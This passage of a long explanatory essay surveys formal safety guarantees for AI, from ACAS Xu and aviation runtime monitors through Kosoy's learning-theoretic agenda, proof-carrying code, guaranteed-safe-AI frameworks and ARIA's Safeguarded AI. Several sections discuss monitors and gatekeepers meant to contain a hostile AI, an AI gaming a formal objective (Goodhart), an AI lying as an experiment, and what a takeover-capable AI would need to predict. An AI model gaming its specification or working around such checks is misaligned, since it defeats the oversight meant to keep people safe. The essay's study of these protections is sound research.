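More importantly, the proofs by Katz and colleagues did not cover flight itself. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of turns, the sensors and what the other aircraft does. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the prototype networks together with a simple model of flight. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies straight, and still found situations that ended in a collision. The networks can therefore have every property that Katz and colleagues proved and still steer an aircraft into another one. The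 National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) had advised developers to state exactly what they claim for a system, since no system is dependable in every respect.

Newer verifiers complete most of these checks within minutes, but each network has only about 13,000 weights. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020, kept the lookup tables.

### Aviation guidance on machine learning

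Aviation regulators are writing guidance for machine learning, starting with limited uses. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. It recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. The same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on systems that finish training before use and that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 it issued its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, open for comment until February 2026. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been working on a joint process standard.

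In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, to show that their data represent those conditions, and to give numerical bounds on how well the model will perform on new data. The regulator has therefore begun to ask for something like a PAC bound, as one requirement among many. The classical bounds for neural networks are so weak that most developers will probably have to rely on held-out test data. The rule of three then applies again, as does the assumption that the data resemble real flights.

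Engineers can avoid relying on the network by adding a monitor, and aviation already has a published standard for doing this. A simple, conventionally verified program monitors the complex component and switches to a backup if the aircraft approaches a set limit. The resulting guarantee holds even if the network is wrong, as it did with KataGo's rule about passing. The monitor works because engineers know which speeds and angles are dangerous and have a simple backup that can keep the aircraft flying. For an AI that writes software or advises a government, nobody has a comparable list of dangerous outputs or a simple program that could take over.

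## Learning agents that can make irreversible mistakes

Without a list of dangerous outputs, an AI would have to learn for itself which actions are dangerous, and it can't safely do that by trial and error if some of the damage is permanent. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, is the fullest attempt to say which theorems should hold for such a learner. She wants a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan towards goals.

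*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three reasons for wanting this theory. With a proof, as in cryptography, the remaining doubt is about a stated list of assumptions. Without a theory, it is hard to be confident that an empirical result will hold for a larger system, a new domain or a different algorithm. A theory's concepts also help people who never calculate with it. For example, it is easier to think about engines if you know what heat, work, temperature and entropy are.

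Developers do extrapolate a model's average loss without a full theory, using scaling laws, but Kosoy is concerned with rare, permanent failures.

She also argues that every basic question about agents matters for safety. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligence, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect people from other, dangerous AI systems. But an AI that has it is probably misaligned, because few possible goals are good, and an effect the designers can't explain is likely to give the AI a bad one. AlphaGo is a partial counterexample. Nobody understood everything in its networks, but it still aimed to win, because its designers had programmed the scoring rules directly. Kosoy's argument is stronger for systems whose goals nobody can write down.

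### Why no learner can avoid every trap

Traps rule out the most obvious guarantee, a sublinear regret bound, under which the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose a learner must choose between actions A and B. In environment 1, A leads to a reward of 1 per step for ever and B leads to 0 for ever. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in, and its first action determines all its later rewards.

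If the learner picks A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T in environment 1 and pT in environment 2. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over a million steps, the learner loses at least 500,000 points on average in one of the two environments. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the learner has no information about which action is safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describes how theorists usually avoid it. Some assume that the learner can recover from any error, or that someone periodically returns it to the start. Others judge the learner only on how well it does from whatever state it has reached. An agent that has entered Hell meets that standard whatever it does, since every action there is equally bad.

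In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind across enough environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions at random in 1 per cent of its steps, and one of the actions is fatal. At each step it has a 1 in 200 chance of taking the fatal action, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is below 1 per cent. This is a problem for surgery or for controlling a spacecraft if no simulator is accurate enough to practise in, but not for a Go program, which can lose millions of practice games.

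Dealing with people creates more traps, because people remember. An AI that lies to see what happens can't make the listener forget the lie.

A learner can still maximise its average reward across the two environments. If it gives environment 1 a probability of 0.9, it should take A. That is the best choice given its beliefs, but the outcome depends on how good those initial beliefs were, and the learner gets no chance to correct them.

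### Passwords and missing hypotheses

Even without traps, an agent can take a long time to learn, as in the password game, where it types digits into a terminal until it finds the right string. If the password has 20 binary digits, an agent that tries the 1,048,576 possibilities in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or some 10 million keystrokes. Yet the game is simple to describe, and the agent can get from any state to any other within about 40 keystrokes.

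Theorists would like regret to depend on how much there is to learn and how far apart the states are. In the password game, each extra digit adds one bit to the description and about two keystrokes to the greatest distance, but it doubles the number of passwords to search. No bound that grows moderately in those two quantities can hold for long passwords.

Kosoy proposes to fix this by treating the password as random, like a coin toss, instead of as something the agent should learn. The agent would then be judged against a policy that knows the rules of the game but has to guess the password. To make this work in general, theorists need a way to separate the structure of an environment from its random details. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of information theory, offers some definitions, but so far Kosoy has only sketched the kind of bound she hopes for.

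A different problem arises when realizability fails, meaning that the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, and thinks them equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 100 flips with 50 heads, Bayes' rule favours the 20 per cent hypothesis by about 3 trillion to one. The learner is now almost certain of a false hypothesis, and nothing in its calculations reveals the error.

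Other agents make this worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends, so neither can include an exact model of the other among their hypotheses.

### Asking an adviser

Since no learner can discover traps safely by itself, Kosoy's 2019 paper gives it an adviser, who may be a person. At each step the agent can act or let the adviser act. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves in every situation. It then works as follows:

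1. Pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follow the best plan under that hypothesis for a set number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take it in this situation according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. Otherwise, let the adviser act.
3. Update the probabilities after each step, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

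Every hypothesis on the list includes an adviser who never enters a trap. So if the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that the adviser might take under all the remaining hypotheses is safe. For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, one that earns a point with each press and one that permanently breaks the machine. The agent asks for help once, sees which button the adviser presses, and can press that button from then on.

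Kosoy proved a regret bound for this agent. If the agent optimizes rewards over roughly the next H steps, its total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of times it asks for help grows as H^(1/4). Making H 10,000 times as large multiplies the total regret by 1,000, so the loss per step falls to a tenth, while the agent makes only ten times as many requests for help.

The bound is weak at realistic scales. For example, an agent might have ten hypotheses, ten actions, an adviser who picks the best action at least a tenth of the time, and recoverable mistakes that lose about ten points each. The bound is then uninformative until H exceeds about 500 million steps, even if an unspecified constant in the theorem is as small as 1. The theorem also covers only environments with a finite number of states.

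The adviser must never do lasting damage, and in every situation must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. Apart from this, the adviser can be quite poor. An adviser who presses safe buttons at random is good enough, and the agent will end up performing much better than the adviser. But a surgeon who makes a fatal error in one operation in a thousand does not qualify, and an agent that learns from this surgeon may conclude that the error is safe.

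In 2021 Kosoy proposed a weaker standard, which she calls the Hippocratic principle, under which the AI should be no more likely to cause a disaster than the human would be without it. The human regularly reports how likely she is to succeed or fail over various periods. The AI predicts several things she might do in the next hour and does the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. If she has a 1 per cent chance of falling into a trap in that hour, choosing among five predictions could raise the risk to about 5 per cent. The AI therefore takes over only when it can show that the likely gains outweigh the added risk. The proposal allows for human mistakes, but it assumes the human can accurately estimate her chance of making a disastrous one.

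### Similar situations

An agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a way to apply advice about one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation as a list of n numbers and assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is about as safe in a nearby one. Their agent predicts what its mentor would do. If the mentor has taken that action in a situation close enough to the current one, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

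Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when the agent can face infinitely many situations and make irreversible mistakes. They think this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such an environment without resets. But when n is large, regret and questions grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps. Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps asks about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10.

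Regret here means the reward the agent loses compared with its mentor, so the theorem holds even if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor crashes the car, the agent may crash it too. Kosoy's theorem assumes more about the adviser, but it guarantees that her agent's performance approaches the best possible.

The agent also needs a good measure of how similar situations are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure that placed the two spots far apart. The network that learned to recognise tanks by brightness had the wrong measure, so a Soviet tank under cloud would have counted as familiar.

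*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. The agent can still achieve sublinear regret if new inputs come independently from one fixed source, though the bound again gets much worse as n grows. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore and sublinear regret is impossible. The approach also requires that doing nothing is safe, which is not true for a car on a motorway.

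### Pessimistic agents

An agent can also avoid traps by assuming the worst about anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

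Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 0.85, so the agent keeps the first two. A familiar plan gives a reward of 0.5 under every model. A new plan gives 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The new plan is better on average, but its worst case is 0.2, so the agent chooses the familiar one. This agent would hardly ever explore, so it also has a mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor decide when it thinks the mentor might do much better.

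Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of disaster. The argument uses a "doom model", which matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation fits the doom model as well as it fits the true one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the doom model in its set and avoids the event.

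The probability that the agent ever causes the event before anything else does is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the doom model's initial probability. If w is one in 100,000, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. The designers don't have to describe the disaster or even think of it, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it. But the mentor must not cause it, because the theorem doesn't cover the mentor's actions.

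This protection can also block harmless and beneficial events, because they have doom models too. The simpler an event is to describe, the more probable its doom model tends to be, so a β high enough to rule out a complicated disaster will usually also rule out simpler new events, such as a new cure, unless the mentor produces them first. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, heads earns twice as much as tails. The mentor chooses between them by flipping a coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more often.

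The agent is also impractical to run. Cohen and Hutter let it use any countable set of models that includes the true world, but acknowledge that calculating with such a large set is intractable. They hope that approximations will keep the agent's good properties. They guarantee its performance only in the long run and don't say how long that is.

### Sets of probabilities

The pessimistic agent still needs one of its models to be exactly right. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to relax that requirement. In this theory a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can make firm predictions about some things and none about others. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set.

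The learner that became certain of a falsehood about a coin could instead have used the hypothesis that heads has some probability between 20 and 90 per cent, which is true of a fair coin. The agent would then value each bet by its worst-case expected reward. A bet that pays 1 point on heads is worth 0.2 and the same bet on tails is worth 0.1, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed 0.3 points to either. It gives up some reward, since each bet has a true expected value of 0.5, but it no longer relies on a false belief. The regret bounds for this kind of learner compare it with the best worst-case reward available under the true hypothesis, which may be low if that hypothesis is vague.

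In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds for a broad class of these problems, in which the distribution at each step can be any in the set and can depend on what the agent has done. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but together they show which of these problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. Their paper does not address how much computation learning would take. In another paper that year, Kosoy studied learners that may give several answers at once. She showed that over N rounds the smallest achievable number of mistakes either stays roughly constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the set of hypotheses.

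None of this requires a human adviser, but all of it takes the reward as given, so somebody still has to supply one that reflects what people want. Regret bounds for sets of probabilities don't remove traps either. To deal with traps, Kosoy is studying "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs and learn from the results. Running a program is usually harmless, so such an agent could learn a lot by calculation before it does anything irreversible.

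### Can anyone define alignment?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that an AI is aligned with a user if it maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated using the user's own beliefs. An AI that starts from those beliefs and then sees more evidence than the user has should make better choices than the user would. By the user's own standards, this is the AI they would choose to run, even if another could start with better beliefs.

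Kosoy's informal plan for building such an AI is called physicalist superimitation. Under each hypothesis about the world, the AI would find all the agents and identify its user, perhaps as the person who can read its screen and whom it can see through a camera. It would then infer what the user wants only from the user as they were before it was switched on, so that it gains nothing by changing them. It would pursue what they want more effectively than they can. The plan assumes that a person has something close to a utility function, and that a mathematical procedure can find it.

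Many people doubt this. In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. He observed that momentum has an exact formula, but biologists have none for an organism's evolutionary fitness, even though the concept is useful. If rationality and alignment are more like fitness, a theorem about them may have to leave out most of what matters.

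Kosoy replied that a general theory should be simpler than a description of any particular case, just as a theory of planets is simpler than a description of Earth. A theory of agents could therefore be simple even if humans are not. That is a reasonable defence of the theory of agents, but her definition of alignment also needs the values of a particular human, which she describes as complicated accidents of evolution.

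Critics often say that people are too irrational to have utility functions. Kosoy answers that people who learn of an irrational habit usually see it as a mistake and try to correct it, which suggests that the habit comes from limited time, limited information or noise rather than from what they want. She adds that anyone who calls an AI "safe" or "good" is already assuming that people have more or less definite values. The sun's centre of mass is not perfectly defined either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it without trouble.

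The sun's centre is easier to pin down than a person's values, because moving the sun's boundary slightly hardly moves its centre. Nobody has shown that different reasonable ways of inferring a person's values would give nearly the same answer. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behaviour alone can't determine what a person values, because any behaviour is ideal according to a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour.

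Kosoy responds by penalising complicated explanations. "She wants to win" is short and accounts for thousands of a chess player's moves, while a function that rewards each of those moves separately is about as long as the list of moves. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions both make an agent's behaviour ideal, they must be equivalent in a certain technical sense. The conjecture was false as stated, though she thinks other versions might be true. So the uniqueness her plan relies on is still unproved, even for ideal agents.

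### Practical objections

No efficient algorithm is known to satisfy all the guarantees that Kosoy wants. Existing efficient algorithms work only in very simple environments without traps. A world with only 100 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10^100 states, so a practical learner would have to exploit the way the world divides into parts. Kosoy has been looking for a mathematical language that can describe such a world while keeping planning feasible. She called that problem "still very much open" in a later review of her agenda.

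Kosoy takes brains and deep learning as evidence that suitable algorithms exist. A critic found it hard to imagine proving a regret bound for a learner that has to discover new concepts, since nobody knows in advance what the concepts are or how many there will be. Kosoy replied that a theorem can cover every case without anyone imagining each one, and that AlphaGo's programmers didn't foresee its strategies either. But those programmers didn't prove that its strategies would be good, so the example shows that people can build a learner without knowing what it will discover, but not whether they can prove anything useful about it.

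The programme's theorems also don't currently apply to the neural networks that companies train. Kosoy told Petillo that she doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works, and because future algorithms may be different. She also wants a theory general enough to include humans, so that an AI could use it to learn their values. In her agenda, she adds that many academics already study deep learning theory, and that a breakthrough there might make AI more powerful before anyone has made it safe. She thinks it plausible that networks such as transformers already exploit the structure she is trying to describe. If so, her theory might eventually apply to them.

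There may also be too little time to develop the theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had supported Kosoy's work, turned to outreach and policy because its leaders believed that dangerous AI would arrive first. In the interview, published in December 2023, Kosoy said she expected such AI to be several decades away. She also argued that laws would only delay dangerous AI, and that people would still need a solution to work on in the meantime. This argument holds even if her forecast was wrong, provided the delay is long enough.

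The wait might have to be very long. Kosoy's plan moves from informal ideas to simplified models and then to more realistic ones. She would count a model as partly realistic if people could build it given 100 years, in a utopian scenario where all other work on AI capabilities had stopped. Automating safety research with AI might shorten the wait. One reviewer of the agenda doubted that many people are thinking hard about what automated researchers should work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems. Another thought that agendas relying on automated research would reduce the risk more than theoretical work of this kind.

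Few people currently work on them. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding appeal by Kosoy that was online in March 2026, describes a group of two, Kosoy and Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. They were working on environments made of parts, metacognitive agents, and agents that learn about one another. Kosoy wanted money to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing.

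## Proposals for AI with proofs of safety

Kosoy wants theorems about the learner itself. Other researchers would instead require a proof about what the learner produces, such as a program, a plan or a set of commands for a machine. A separate, much simpler program would check the proof before anyone acted on the output, so nobody would need to understand how the AI arrived at that output.

This approach is consistent with most of the argument from AlphaGo. The learner can be opaque and have no useful guarantee, as long as everything it proposes is checked before it takes effect. AlphaGo's search considered only legal moves. These proposals would extend the check to safety, which is much harder to define than legality.

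### Proof-carrying code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. If proofs were strings of 100 binary digits, there would be about 10^30 candidates to search. An AI that could split the problem into two independent halves would have to search only about 2 × 10^15, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find many such splits. The checker stays simple however sophisticated the search becomes. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, and people can rely on it even if a hostile AI wrote the proof.

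Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the same rule by operating only with a proof of safety. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and releases the virus from drones. The AI chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require such a proof. If anyone tampered with a chip, it would erase its secret keys.

They expect neural networks to discover algorithms and other AI tools to rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code, which is easier to verify and would run in place of the networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success in which a network learned to add binary numbers and an automatic tool turned what it had learned into Python code. He and a colleague then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly, including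 numbers the network never saw in training. Addition, like finding the largest number in a list, has an exact definition.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI might find. This inference is sound for an exact model of a computer. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

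Computability theory allows safety proofs about particular programs, although a common objection is that it makes them impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. These theorems rule out a verifier that reaches the right verdict on every program. Omohundro answers that engineers can design their systems to be provable. A verifier can also reject every program it fails to prove safe, which keeps it from approving an unsafe program but means it will reject some safe ones.

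In his talk, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which produce statistics rather than proofs, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative evidence of safety more than it supports requiring proofs.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

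Suppose an AI proposes a plan for balancing an electricity grid. The verifier uses the world model to work out what could happen if the grid followed the plan. It compares these outcomes with the specification, which has to use the world model's terms. If the model leaves out the temperature of power lines, the specification can't limit it. If the chance of an unacceptable outcome is provably low enough, the verifier issues a certificate that other people can check, and the plan goes ahead. A monitor then compares events with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't match.

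Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | An AI that generates causal models, tested against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
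| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the AI's internal states as well |
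| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | A search like level 6 that tries likely failures first |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

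They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their looser formal definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. Such guarantees may take effect too late to be useful, as in Kosoy's password game. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

A world model might be easier to write than a proof about the learner. In chess, for example, the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that other domains are similar, though they call this an empirical question.

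Specifications range from nearly finished to barely started. When an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification is mostly that both versions do the same thing. For an AI that diagnoses disease, Dalrymple and colleagues list "a model of the human body" as part of the world model, and accurate diagnosis and effective treatment as the specification. Harmful advice from a chatbot is difficult to rule out because whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

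If designers replace "harm" with something measurable, the AI may game the measure. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that a formal objective will always miss some of what its developers intended, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will make the gap dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the optimisation pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further once it has found an acceptable plan. This doesn't show that the plans the specification accepts are good.

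### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no proof can guarantee a self-driving car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and for rules that would prevent all accidents if every driver followed them.

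One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

The rear car travels at speed v and the lead car at speed u. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, while the lead car brakes at B or less. If d is negative, any gap is enough.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31.5 metres during its response time and reaches 33 m/s, then needs another 136.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 111 metres. In this worst case, the rear car is faster than the lead car until the rear car stops, so the gap shrinks the whole time and the proof only has to compare where the cars stop.

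The world model here consists of the laws of motion and four limits, and the specification is that the cars don't touch. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the car's software chooses its speed, so a neural network could drive while a monitor like those in aviation enforces the gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that cars following these rules don't collide with the car in front.

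Now suppose the lead car can brake at 10 m/s². It stops in 45 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of about 123 metres. If the rear car has kept only 111 metres, and reacts and brakes as badly as the model allows, it hits the stationary lead car at about 34 km/h. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about braking is false, and checking the proof would not reveal this. The error could also go unnoticed for years on the road, because a rear car that brakes at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 stops in time.

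*Slow Down, Move Over* also describes monitors, derived from the formal model, that check whether a simulated car's behaviour matches the model. A similar monitor on the road could detect that the lead car was braking at 10 m/s², but by then the gap would already be too short. Designers could assume from the start that every car brakes that hard, but cars would then have to leave longer gaps everywhere. At 30 m/s, 111 metres is already a gap of 3.7 seconds, almost twice the two seconds that many drivers learn to leave, and other cars would probably move into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid driving so cautious that it blocks traffic, and left the values of the limits for regulators to discuss.

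The proof also assumes that the car measures its distance to the lead car correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensors for this, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours. The arithmetic is plausible if the sensors fail independently. If each of two systems misses a car once in about 32,000 hours, both miss it together about once in a billion hours, and by the rule of three, testing each system takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. But heavy rain could impair both systems at once, so their failures may not be independent.

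### Can anyone model the rest of the world?

In 2024 a critic on LessWrong argued that the most serious AI threats have no model comparable to the laws of motion. To show what verification covers today, the critic cited the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified the design of a computer that helped it land, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

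Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a DNA synthesiser that makes a sequence only if its risk of harmful use is provably below a limit. The critic argued that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people requires simulating a human body. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a single living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterium.

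A perfect model would also need accurate starting conditions. In 2024 researchers at Google and elsewhere published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes of data. In a model of society, it may also be unclear what to measure. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong date, so a model of misinformation would have to include what people come to believe.

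Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They accept that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, and they propose inferring those facts cautiously from data. For human behaviour, they suggest specifying a set of things people might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and proving safety for the whole set. The following-distance rule does this by assuming a limit on how hard the lead driver can brake, without predicting whether the driver will brake. But the more behaviours a model allows, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe.

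Proponents also want the guarantee to account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps shows that the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, that is about 92 per cent for a day but only 7.5 per cent for 30 days. Operators could therefore approve a system for a short period and shut it down unless it passed again. But ε is hard to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a traffic simulator might predict one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly and still miss a rare manoeuvre by a new program that confuses other drivers. An AI that invents new plans would keep moving outside the conditions in which people had tested the model.

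Another reply is that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the AI's model might be as opaque as the AI, and an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a verifier has to rule out every such plan. Dalrymple and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

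Omohundro replied to the critic that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events and that engineers have reliable models built on them. Others doubted that anyone could derive such models from basic physics without a great deal of measurement. One participant asked how a programmer, even after proving that a program does what it should, could prove that its ordinary requests would never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The proof would have to include every system the program might reach.

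Omohundro then explained that his main aim was to secure infrastructure against attack by AI, a much narrower goal than proving that an AI will behave well everywhere. A verified security system can keep an AI out even if nobody can model how the AI thinks. But an AI might find a way to cause harm that avoids the protected systems.

In a related discussion about cars, a participant suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's author agreed and changed its title. The name suits the following-distance rule because it draws attention to the figure of 8 m/s² that the proof assumes.

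### Bounds on the probability of harm

If nobody can write one correct world model, an AI could consider many at once. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to train neural networks to estimate how probable each theory of the world is, given the data. With more training, the estimates should approach the exact probabilities.

In a 2024 paper, Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues showed how to get a safety bound from such probabilities. For each proposed action, a guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts. It picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as the upper limit for the action.

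| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

Here the guardrail picks theory C, sets the limit at 50 per cent and would presumably block the action. The limit is valid whenever the true theory is the most probable one. If A is true, for example, C is less probable than A but has a larger product, so it must predict more harm. With enough independent data from one source, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, provided it is among the theories considered. Bengio and colleagues also derived a bound for data that are not independent.

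The guardrail is very cautious. If A is true, it has blocked an action with only a one in 1,000 chance of harm. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it gives up some harmless actions in exchange for safety. Any practical version would also use a neural network's estimates of the probabilities, which could be wrong, so its bound would be estimated rather than proved. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could serve as a guardrail for other systems.

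### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded related work since 2024 through *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that David Dalrymple designed. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page. Dalrymple originally hoped to demonstrate useful AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

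The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says he cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire the necessary skills. ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. It had wanted to offer a safer way to use powerful AI than an open chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but it now considers that hypothesis false.

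Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, says in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI to building verification tools. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One idea is a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

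This is close to the narrower aim Omohundro described. A verified firewall would limit what a hostile AI could break into, but it wouldn't show that any AI was safe to run. The new aim also has better evidence to support it. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

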